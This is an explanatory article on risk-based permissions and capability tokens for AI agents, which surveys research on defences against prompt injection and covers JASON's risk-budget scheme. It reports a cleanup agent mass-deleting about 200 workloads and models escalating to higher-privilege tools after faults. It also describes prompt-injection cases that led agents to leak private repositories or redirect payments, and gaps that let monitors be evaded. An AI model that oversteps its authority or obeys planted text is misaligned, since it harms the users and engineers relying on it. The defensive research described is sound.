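# Risk-based permissions and trust management for autonomous AI agents

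## What agent permissions are and why fixed grants fall short

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, editing code, moving money or deleting files, and other software carries them out. A permission is what someone allows the agent to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Most computer systems give permissions as fixed grants. The agent is either allowed to delete files or not, and this stays the same until somebody edits a setting. In risk-based schemes, permission depends instead on how much harm an action could do, how the agent has behaved before, or both.

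In the AI Engineer World's Fair talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Sachin Malhotra (2026) gave an example of a fixed grant going wrong. Malhotra is on the team that runs Anthropic's systems for testing and merging code. An unattended agent doing cleanup listed workloads (running computing jobs) that no longer looked useful and prepared to delete them. One stage of its command pipeline then evaluated to nothing, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some were long-running training jobs, and Malhotra says a number of these may have had no saved checkpoint, so it is unknown how much work was permanently lost.

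The agent was using Malhotra's own access token, and no rule forbade him to delete those workloads. Malhotra objects to the obvious fix, removing the delete permission, because the agent will eventually encounter something it should delete, and a person would again have to press Enter on its behalf. After the incident, a neighbouring team capped deletions per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace (a named partition of the system). People can bypass the cap, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after a few tens of workloads. That would have been a large improvement, but those running jobs belonged to other people, and nobody could have restored them.

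### How an agent comes to have authority

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request, and a host program executes the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this a tool invocation, defined broadly as any request, made through a model, that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something. The request succeeds because the host attaches a credential the receiving service accepts, typically a token or key. Checking the credential establishes who is calling (authentication). Authorization is the separate question of whether this caller may do this particular thing for this person and this task, so an agent can hold a valid token without having the authority for a specific request.

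The credential comes either from a user, who delegates authority so that the agent can act as them, or from the agent's own identity, which has rights attached. Malhotra's agent had delegated authority. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that in both cases the authority is fixed when the credential is issued, and that the part of the agent that plans its actions can't see it.

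An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for it. Security writers often use the word more loosely; Surapani and colleagues count five layers of principals, from the human user down to the tool itself. The narrower sense matters most when money is lost. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that on 24 November 2026 the American bank Wells Fargo introduced terms that make customers responsible for what their AI agents do in their accounts, including mistakes. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agreement as saying that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The customer is therefore the principal, and the bank does no further checking.

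### Too wide or too narrow

The standard advice is to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the authority it needs to do its job. This works well enough for a phone app with one purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that it's hard to apply to agents because a language model can carry out many different kinds of function, so there is no single job that determines the minimum. The paper describes the usual outcome as an agent with the same access to every tool, whether the task needs it or not.

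Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code in repositories. If the user signs in with a broad classic access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools on that repository. The agent doesn't need the rest of its access for this task, and an attacker could exploit it.

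In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In a reported case that Parkinson and colleagues cite, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them, and the agent's token permitted every step. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of the model, because the agent uses the user's authority to act on text from a source that has none. This can easily happen with an email inbox, which the agent has good reason to read and any stranger can write to. Prompt injection is a new form of the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority gets a program that legitimately has it to use it for them.

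A token restricted to reading that one repository would have prevented the leak. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. An agent with a narrow grant has to keep requesting more access, and people who get many such requests tend to approve nearly all of them.

An agent's own restraint is a poor substitute for a limit it can't cross, because restraint varies by model and weakens when a task becomes difficult. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher, and any of the six could finish the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults such as connection errors. Six of the models used a stronger tool than necessary in over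 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so most often, in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed under 10%. Difficulty affected the better models too. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it moved to one in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

A theoretical argument against fixed grants also exists, but it proves less than its proponents want. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, shows that no procedure can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate a given set of permissions. The proof builds an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and performs a forbidden deletion if and only if that program halts. A perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This rules out a general method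 for certifying agents before they run, but a gate outside the agent can still refuse the deletion when it is requested, because the gate doesn't need to predict anything. The problem with fixed grants is that they continue to allow an action after a change in circumstances, which may make a previously sensible action disastrous.

### The risk of an action

If permission is to depend on risk, someone has to say what risk is. The simplest definition multiplies two numbers:

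risk of an action = probability of failure × residual loss

Failure here means that the action is wrong for the task or the situation. Residual loss, as Mohammadi (2026) uses the term in *The Irreversibility Budget*, is the harm that remains after compensation, recovery and revocation. The paper compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract. All three might have the same price but lead to very different losses if they turn out to be mistakes.

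Take an agent that is wrong 2% of the time at everything it does, and give it three jobs. The figures are invented.

| Action | Face value | Recoverable if wrong | Residual loss | Risk at 2% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email for a person to review | none | everything but a moment's reading | $1 | $0.02 |
| Refund a customer, with a right to reverse it | $1,000 | $900 | $100 | $2 |
| Wire money to an outside account | $1,000 | nothing | $1,000 | $20 |

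The wire carries ten times the risk of the refund, though both move the same sum. The draft carries almost no risk as long as it remains a draft. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes default weights for irreversibility on a scale from 0 to 1: 0 for reading, 0.10 for writing to a file under version control, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for a committed financial transaction and 1 for a permanent deletion. These defaults would give the refund and the wire the same weight if both counted as committed transactions, so the deployer has to override them where an action can be reversed, as the paper advises.

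*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits the second factor further. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", the extent over which the harm is felt. This distinction fits the deleted workloads well, because removing one stale job and removing 200 live ones used the same verb and the same permission but differed almost entirely in blast radius.

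*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether considering the consequences of an action works better than just checking the actions an agent is least sure about. In the simulation, agents took 20 actions in a row, and each method had the same set of checks and used the same amount of computing. When the checks went to the actions most likely to fail, 14.75% of runs still contained a serious harmful error. Ranking actions by probability of failure times consequence reduced this to 5.82%. Ranking by consequence alone reduced it to 4.38%, but total harm was somewhat higher because smaller errors were missed. Both of these rankings also sent about twice as many actions to a human for approval. The percentages don't carry over to real deployments, because Zhang and colleagues assumed how effective the checks were (in their simulator, human approval removes 96% of failures). The ordering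 still suggests that an agent's uncertainty is a bad guide to which of its mistakes will do serious harm.

### How harmful, and how reliable

The formula separates the harm an action could do from the reliability of the agent requesting it, two factors that permission schemes often conflate. The potential harm depends on the tool, the amount and the chance of undoing the action, and is the same whichever agent makes the request. Judging an agent's reliability requires a log of its past behaviour.

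Reliability is also different from ability, which is what an agent can do at its best. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve metrics. They tested, among other things, whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with a rephrased request, and whether its stated confidence matches its success rate. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Succeeding at harder tasks than its predecessor is therefore not enough to justify giving an agent wider permissions.

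In the same study, Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score from the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They leave this score out of the overall average because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, which averaging would hide. The formula above can also hide severe failures. If the wire transfer's failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, its risk would fall to $1, below the refund's risk at a 2% failure rate. By this measure, the wire would deserve more trust than the refund, even though a bad wire would still cost $1,000 and a bad refund $100.

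A track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent has completed 1,000 independent, similar refunds without a mistake, the usual 95% confidence bound puts its failure rate below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of trials). That may be good enough for the next $1,000 refund. For a $1 million wire, the expected loss could still be as high as $3,000, even assuming that success at refunds predicts success at wires. And a record from ordinary use is little evidence of how an agent will behave after reading a planted instruction. Partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their measurements and define reliability as behaviour under natural variation and incidental faults.

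Shi and colleagues propose a rule that divides trust in the agent by the risk of the action. The system allows the action if the result is above an upper threshold, refuses it if the result is below a lower one, and asks a person in between. Trust here means confidence in the agent's current state and in the sources it has been reading, so it can fall as soon as the agent reads a suspicious web page. This is a real improvement on a fixed grant, but because the rule divides trust by risk, enough trust will justify any action whose risk is finite. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* concludes, by contrast, that neither review nor the ability to undo actions can substitute for removing the agent's means of doing irreversible harm. If this is right, some actions should stay unavailable to an agent however good its record is.

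Four families of scheme control agent permissions in different ways. Capabilities, in the security sense, are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and grant a stated right over it. They limit what an agent can reach, mostly without regard to its history. Budgets subtract an amount for each action's risk from an allowance for the period, and stop the agent or send it to a person when the allowance runs out. Insurance-style schemes are a kind of budget. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), for example, prices each action against a safe default and draws on a remaining reserve. Reputation schemes widen or narrow an agent's permissions according to its track record, which may stay inside one company or be visible to parties that have never dealt with the agent. Credit schemes let an agent act up to the amount that a particular party is willing to lose to another.

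## Capability tokens that limit what an agent can reach

Computer scientists have discussed capabilities since the 1960s, but the best-known argument for them comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

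The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two, and authority over things other than files needed separate mechanisms. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it, so the customer must supply a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. A customer with no right to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it.

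Ambient authority means the rights a program has only because of whose session it runs in, such as an agent's rights when it runs under its user's login.

### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Developers usually limit an agent by choosing which tools to offer it. Mellafe Zuvic argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) that this leaves the confused deputy problem unsolved. ("Capability" in the title means the availability of a tool, not a token in Hardy's sense.) Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. None had, by default, a fixed check that compares the actual values in a tool call with a policy before the tool runs. LangChain and LlamaIndex, for instance, look up the requested tool and rely on a description of the form its arguments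 should take, which a stranger's account number would satisfy.

In a demonstration with simulated payments, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call that redirected a merchant's payouts, and LangChain carried it out. ScopeGate, a checking program that accompanies the study, refused the same call because the new account wasn't on a list the operator had written beforehand. ScopeGate also refuses amounts above a ceiling and any tool the policy doesn't mention. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again, and it allowed ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by the program's own author, and an early version let through an amount whose value was "not a number".

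The gap is only in the defaults, since developers can add their own check. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote servers. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill the gap. They give partial credit to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, because each of its tokens works at only one server. But MCP has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent hands work to another.

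Two systems from 2025 had already moved the decision out of the model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls against a list of rules. Each rule allows a tool only with certain argument values, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first list from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An exact logic solver then determines whether the new list would allow anything the old one didn't. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. Only 6% of changes needed approval in the paper's tests. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every request for wider permissions was approved automatically.

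CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program, while the other processes untrusted text and has no tools (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Planted text can therefore change a value that the plan uses, but it can't add a step. CaMeL also attaches what it calls capabilities to each value, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a record of where the value came from and who may read it. These capabilities are labels on data rather than tokens, and CaMeL checks them against a policy at each tool call. However, on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

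### Paying one invoice with AgentCap

AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao present in *AGENTCAP* (2026), is closer to Hardy's idea because it requires a signed token for everything an agent does. A wrapper is the agent's only route to its tools, a policy engine issues the tokens, and a gateway in front of the tools checks them. The language model still selects each action to attempt, but deterministic code allows or blocks it.

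Suppose a small company tells its agent to pay Harrow Paper $1,200 for invoice 118, using the account in the supplier list. The agent needs to read one file and make one payment. The payment column below follows the sample banking policy in *AGENTCAP*, and the rest of the example is invented.

| | Token for reading | Token for paying |
|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | read invoice 118 | write to the company account's transfers |
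| Declared purpose | pay a bill | pay a bill |
| Calls allowed | 1 | 1 |
| Lifetime | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Token the agent must already hold | none | one for checking the balance |
| Argument whose source the engine checks | none | payee |

When the agent requests the payment, the policy engine applies seven tests in order:

1. The agent isn't suspended.
2. The tool is in the catalogue.
3. The payee comes from an acceptable source.
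4. The declared purpose is on the list for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds the prerequisite token.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a channel to the outside.

If the request passes all seven tests, the engine signs a token for this agent and this session. The fourth test only prevents the agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another. Passing it isn't evidence of good intentions, because the model declares its purpose itself.

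The third test matters most for this payment. Whoever writes the policy marks the user's instruction and certain fields as trusted, and free text, such as the body of an invoice, as untrusted. The engine refuses a payee that appears only in untrusted material. If someone alters the invoice to show a different account, the request fails, but Harrow's real account passes because it is also in the supplier list. The test would also refuse to pay a new supplier's genuine first invoice until someone added the account to the list.

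The agent then presents the token with its call. The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time, revocation status and remaining calls, and whether the agent, action and resource match those in the token. If every check passes, it forwards the call to the bank. A second payment with the same token fails because the token allows only one call.

The sample policy checks the source of the payee but not of the amount, and the token has no field for either, so an invoice altered to read $12,000 would pass. The policy could also check the source of the amount, but the user would then have to state the amount or keep it in a trusted record, which removes some of the convenience of having an agent read the invoice.

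### Handing a token to another agent

Agents often pass part of a job to other agents. The simplest way is to share a login, which Bucci, Caballero and colleagues call impersonation in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*. The owner then can't cut off the second agent without also cutting off the first, and can't tell from the log which agent acted. Delegation instead gives each agent its own permission, which the owner can trace and revoke separately.

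Capability systems also require attenuation, which means that authority can shrink as it passes along a chain but can never grow. In AgentCap, a token derived from another must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed, and the primes mark the new token. Each agent signs the token it passes on, and the gateway verifies every link back to the policy engine. A sub-agent that receives the payment token could have less time to use it, but it couldn't get a token for Harrow alone, because the resource has to stay the same.

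*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) defines a grant by its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data involved, the operations, the destinations and the number of further handovers. A child grant must stay within its parent's limits on everything except the holder. If a payment agent uses a sub-agent to write a confirmation, the sub-agent might be allowed only to send the payment reference to the user. A list of approved destinations can't set this limit. In five test cases a worker tried to send the wrong kind of data to an approved destination, and in five others it acted after the user had cancelled the task. The list allowed all ten actions, and DelegateGuard refused them.

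OAuth, a standard used in many logins that connect one service to another, can already narrow a token's permissions, but the holder has to contact the issuing server at each handover. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) proposes letting a holder restrict a token to particular tools and argument values without contacting anyone. The receiving service could verify the whole delegation chain from the original issuer's public key. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

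Agents can get around limits on delegation. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026) describes bans on further delegation as an anti-pattern, because a token holder can always make requests on another agent's behalf, and the log then shows the wrong party. The same objection applies to AgentCap's limit on the length of a delegation chain. The foundation also considers bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, dangerous at every layer because they turn up in logs and in the text that models read. AgentCap ties each token to one agent and session, so an agent in another session can't use a copy.

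A handover between agents can also turn data into instructions, even when each agent is secured individually. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent put text from a database into its request to another, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and followed an instruction planted in the database. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels.

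### Taking authority back

Cancelling a task should cancel everything derived from it. In DelegateGuard, revoking a capability disables all its descendants, so a worker that picks up a queued job after the user has cancelled cannot act on it. AgentCap's gateway also checks every link of the chain for a revocation before it accepts a call.

A revocation has to reach the gateway to take effect, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation found that this depends on a live connection in all the main standards it compared. In OAuth, a service that verifies signed tokens by itself keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. Short lifetimes reduce the delay, but an agent working at the rate of Malhotra's cleanup agent could still make about 67 deletions in 30 seconds, so the limit of one call per token matters more.

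AgentCap also revokes tokens automatically. Each agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8 by default and changes after every outcome:

normal outcome: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

anomaly: t′ = 0.7t

An anomaly is either a refused request or a completed call that the surrounding system flags. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its write permissions after the second anomaly and all remaining permissions after the third.

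These defaults fit badly with the sample payment policy, which requires a score of at least 0.8. One refusal lowers the agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row before it can get another payment token. An attacker who can't steal money could therefore still block payments by planting text that provokes a single refused request. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and the legitimate request in every trial went through, but they didn't test this kind of disruption.

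### What AgentCap stopped and what it cost

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran agents with and without AgentCap on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases with an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases with an attack, and they added 51 without one. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without AgentCap first, then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Fall in clean tasks completed |
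|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and checking one took 80, which is negligible next to a language model's response time. The main drawback is that the system refuses some legitimate work. On AgentDojo, the drops of 3.1 and 7.2 points amount to three and seven of the 97 clean tasks.

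The impressive zeros for GPT-5.4 are not due to AgentCap alone. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent, or used arguments and data fields that the policy left unprotected. The policies were fixed before the tests, so GPT-5.4 presumably resisted these attacks itself, despite the same gaps. Each figure also comes from a single run, and the attacks were standard ones not adapted to AgentCap. The researchers leave adaptive attackers to future work.

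In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap and Progent stopped about the same share of attacks, but AgentCap completed more tasks both without attacks (78.35% against 68.04%) and under attack (74.88% against 59.64%). However, the researchers who ran the comparison wrote AgentCap's policies themselves after reading the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, while a language model wrote Progent's during each run. Some of AgentCap's advantage may come from its better-informed policy authors.

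### Choosing the scope

A capability system enforces whatever scope somebody gives it, including any mistakes in it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by keeping DelegateGuard unchanged and varying only the initial grant. None of 45 attacks succeeded with a minimal grant, but 30 did when they added one outside destination for convenience. Mistakes can also make a grant useless. In a customer-service policy for AgentCap, an automatic checker found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer because two rules contradicted each other.

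Writing a policy by hand for every task isn't practical, and language models make serious errors when they write them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model wrote policies in a single attempt, 62.5% of those meant to forbid something were wrong, often because they had no rule forbidding it. Of the policies that depended on who owned a record, 60% lacked the ownership condition.

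Users don't necessarily do better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Those who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's unrequested activity than those who decided whether to approve each action. The rule-setters chose "ask me" 114 of 140 times, then approved much of what the agent proposed.

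A policy derived from the user's own request seems safer, but the system must correctly identify which words are the user's. In long sessions, software condenses earlier conversation into a summary, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can place this summary where a user message would go. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that a policy generator then treats text from documents as the user's instructions. In one test, the user had already named a payee for the rent, and a planted notice gave a different account. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the planted account in 91% of cases with one generator and 59% with another. Policies based on the user's actual words never did. Even a narrow, correctly enforced grant can therefore allow payment to the wrong payee.

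Their remedy is to authenticate the user's messages on arrival and give only those to the policy generator. This doesn't help when the user lets a document determine the payee. Fei and colleagues prove that a system which sees only text can refuse forged records more often than genuine ones only to the extent that the two look different. The company therefore needs a supplier list or some other way to verify the source of Harrow's invoice, and a better model for reading invoices wouldn't be a substitute.

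### Misuse within the scope

Even a well-chosen scope leaves room for misuse. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a monitor checks the actor, purpose, type of data and destination of a message but not its content, it must treat a harmless message and one containing a secret alike whenever those details match. A secret can then leak through any approved destination that outsiders can read. In their tests with a conversing agent, DelegateGuard reduced the runs with a leak from 38 of 45 to 9 of 45. All nine involved code review, where the agent had to post comments that outsiders could see. In a related test, a filter that inspected content stopped every leak, but only 20% of the legitimate tasks were completed.

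Capabilities also don't normally limit how often an agent acts. An AgentCap token may allow one payment, but the agent can request another token for the next one, and the policy language has no field for limiting the total number of tokens or amount of money. An agent that paid Harrow the same $1,200 every minute could pass all seven tests each time, and its trust score would rise unless something else flagged the payments. Other designs make the token part of a budget by giving it a spending limit or charging a toll for each use.

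Defenders of capabilities reply that a small scope limits the damage whatever the agent intends. Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that only needs to check a bank balance. Without permission to spend, it can't spend the money even if it tries. This argument doesn't depend on detecting an attack or understanding the model. It also applies to mistakes. Yang and colleagues found agents switching to more powerful tools after a fault, which an agent can't do without tokens for those tools.

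Dantuluri and Sundi judge a system by the bound on what an agent could do if an attacker controlled everything its model wrote. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with a shared credential could reach all 8,100, while one with a narrowed token could reach 1.5 on average. The size of the gap reflects the size of the environment they chose, but in other systems too, the number of actions a narrowed token allows depends on the task and doesn't grow as a company connects more tools.

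The reply is convincing for a task like Harrow's invoice. If the policy fixes the payee, the amount and the number of payments, the worst outcome is that Harrow gets $1,200 it wasn't owed, and the company can ask for it back. The reply is weaker for an agent that issues refunds all day, because the tokens it needs for its ordinary work add up to a large sum even if each one covers a small amount. It also depends on someone other than the agent deciding what each token should cover. Requiring a separate token for every workload that Malhotra's cleanup agent deleted would have helped only if the policy engine had its own record of which workloads were still in use. Without that record, the agent could have requested 200 narrow tokens and used each one once.

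## The JASON proposal to ration risk with tokens

AgentCap has no limit on total risk. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed one for people who handle secret documents. Its report for the Department of Defense, *Horizontal Integration*, also uses the word "token", but for a unit of risk that people spend to get access.

JASON criticised a system that classifies each document by the damage its disclosure could do and lets people with the right clearance read it. Military users often avoided it. The Washington Times (2004) reported that troops handled Predator drone imagery as unclassified and protected it with improvised rules, and that people quietly underclassified documents so they could carry them between meetings.

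JASON thought the government was wrong to try to minimise risk. *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (Secrecy News, 2004) quotes its argument that every operation carries some risk, so a government that accepts none has to stop operating. JASON said the government should instead decide how many secret and top secret documents it can accept losing in a year, then share more information until risk reaches "its tolerable maximum (but no higher)".

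One token is the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. JASON called this soft access and considered it less risky than hard access, which means giving the same person a paper copy. Someone can carry a paper copy out of the building, photocopy it or lose it, and it still exists the next day. Hard access therefore requires more tokens, which gives a person who only wants to check a fact a reason to choose the screen.

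*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) summarises JASON's plan. The organisation measures the risk of each kind of access, sets a maximum risk for any one document, and limits total expected harm by capping the number of tokens it issues. The number of tokens needed for each access is its risk multiplied by the damage that disclosure would do. Tokens pass down from the top of the organisation through its departments, and employees can request more. For example, a unit with 1,000 tokens a month could view 1,000 ordinary documents on screen at one token each, or hand out 100 on paper if each copy took ten tokens (an invented figure).

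### Calculating the charge for one request

JASON didn't explain how to calculate these risks. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), by a team from IBM and the Department of Defense, proposed a method. It starts from the usual rule that a person may read a document if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity. In effect, this rule sets the probability of a leak at zero for anyone with enough clearance and at one for everyone else. Cheng and colleagues point out that people with high clearances are responsible for most leaks, so they replaced these two values with a probability that is never zero.

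For a person with clearance *s* and a document with sensitivity *o*, the calculation is:

temptation = a^(o − s) / (m − o)

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(temptation − mid)))

P = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂

risk = P × a^o

P₁ is the probability of a deliberate leak. P₂ is the probability of an accidental leak, minus the amount the organisation accepts because the person needs the information. The last line multiplies the combined probability by the document's value, which grows by a factor of *a* with each sensitivity level. The constant *m* is above the highest permitted sensitivity. Temptation approaches infinity as a document's sensitivity approaches *m*, because Cheng and colleagues think a machine shouldn't make decisions about documents that sensitive.

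Suppose an analyst with clearance 5 requests a document of sensitivity 6. The paper's sample settings are a = 10, m = 11, k = 1 and mid = 3. Temptation is 10/5 = 2, so P₁ is 1/(1 + e), or 0.2689. If the analyst needs the document badly enough for P₂ to be zero, the risk is 0.2689 × 1,000,000 = 268,900 units.

The system then compares this number with a soft boundary and a hard boundary. It allows any request below the soft boundary and refuses any above the hard one. Between the two, it allows the request but takes precautions, such as closer auditing, and charges the person's risk budget for the amount above the soft boundary. The table uses invented boundaries of 100,000 and 600,000.

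| Clearance | Probability of a leak | Risk | Decision | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | almost 1 | 1,000,000 | refuse | none |
| 5 | 0.2689 | 268,900 | allow and charge | 168,900 |
| 6 | 0.0573 | 57,300 | allow | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0474 | 47,400 | allow | 0 |

With a monthly budget of 500,000, the analyst could read only two such documents. The organisation can also move the boundaries. Cheng and colleagues imagine a brokerage that widens access to its secrets during a market upheaval, when ignorance could be very costly, and tightens it afterwards.

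The organisation's total risk can exceed the sum of everyone's budgets if the system deducts only the risk above the soft boundary, though Cheng and colleagues write that the total always stays below that sum. The analyst's two documents carry 537,800 units of risk but only 337,800 are deducted, and a colleague with clearance 6 can read any number of such documents with no deduction. The team's prototype, built for an experimental IBM data-analysis system called System S, avoids the problem by deducting the whole risk of each request. It also lets users set a maximum risk for a question, then offers several ways of answering it within that limit.

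### Guessed probabilities

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are guesses, and require only that a request which seems riskier gets a higher probability. The absolute numbers mean little. In the sample settings, even the most trusted reader has a 4.7% chance of deliberately leaking the document, which is too high to take literally. Small adjustments also have large effects. Raising mid from 3 to 4 reduces the analyst's probability of leaking to 0.1192 and the charge from 168,900 to 19,200.

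Molloy and colleagues reply that every access rule depends on guesses about who will misuse what, and that a risk-based system at least makes those guesses explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers the old clearance rule, which implies that the probability of misuse is either 0 or 1 and is certainly wrong. They add that a limit on tokens holds even if the risk estimates are inaccurate. That is true, but the limit doesn't cap actual losses. If leaks are ten times as likely as estimated, an organisation can stay within its token budget and still lose ten times as many documents as it planned to.

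Better estimates require data, but leaks are rare and often go unnoticed. The outcomes of an agent's refunds are much easier to count. Sensitivity can also be uncertain, and it can change, for instance when an operation ends and its plans no longer matter. Clark, Tapiador and colleagues (2010) addressed both problems in *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, a follow-up to the IBM model.

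### Dividing and trading the allowance

Someone still has to divide the total among the users. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating each user's budget like a credit line. Managers would periodically compare the results a person achieved with the risk they took, then reward good returns and adjust the limit. Another option is a market in which employees trade risk allowances for an internal currency. Employees could buy more allowance when they expect a document to be very useful, and sell any they have no good use for.

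Molloy and colleagues simulated such a market. With tokens allocated in advance, employees used only about 15% of the organisation's risk budget, because many had too few tokens for the documents they wanted while others had tokens left over. With an auction, they used about 92–95%. The ordinary clearance rule produced more benefit than the market but far more harm, and was more likely to end in a net loss.

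These results favour trading over a fixed allocation, but they don't show that a market is better than JASON's own plan. Molloy and colleagues left out requests to managers and allocation through the hierarchy because both were hard to simulate. They also had no real data on leaks, and they assumed that the system's risk estimates were always within one standard deviation of the truth, which removes most of the difficulty of estimating risk.

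If people can keep or buy tokens, they could hoard them. An employee could buy up tokens to stop colleagues working, or save them for one very damaging purchase. Molloy and colleagues propose raising the price of access for anyone who accumulates tokens, and paying bonuses that depend on everybody's results, so that blocking colleagues costs the hoarder money. An expiry date would also discourage saving, but it would give people a reason to spend leftover tokens on documents they barely need. A market reduces this incentive because people can sell their leftover tokens instead.

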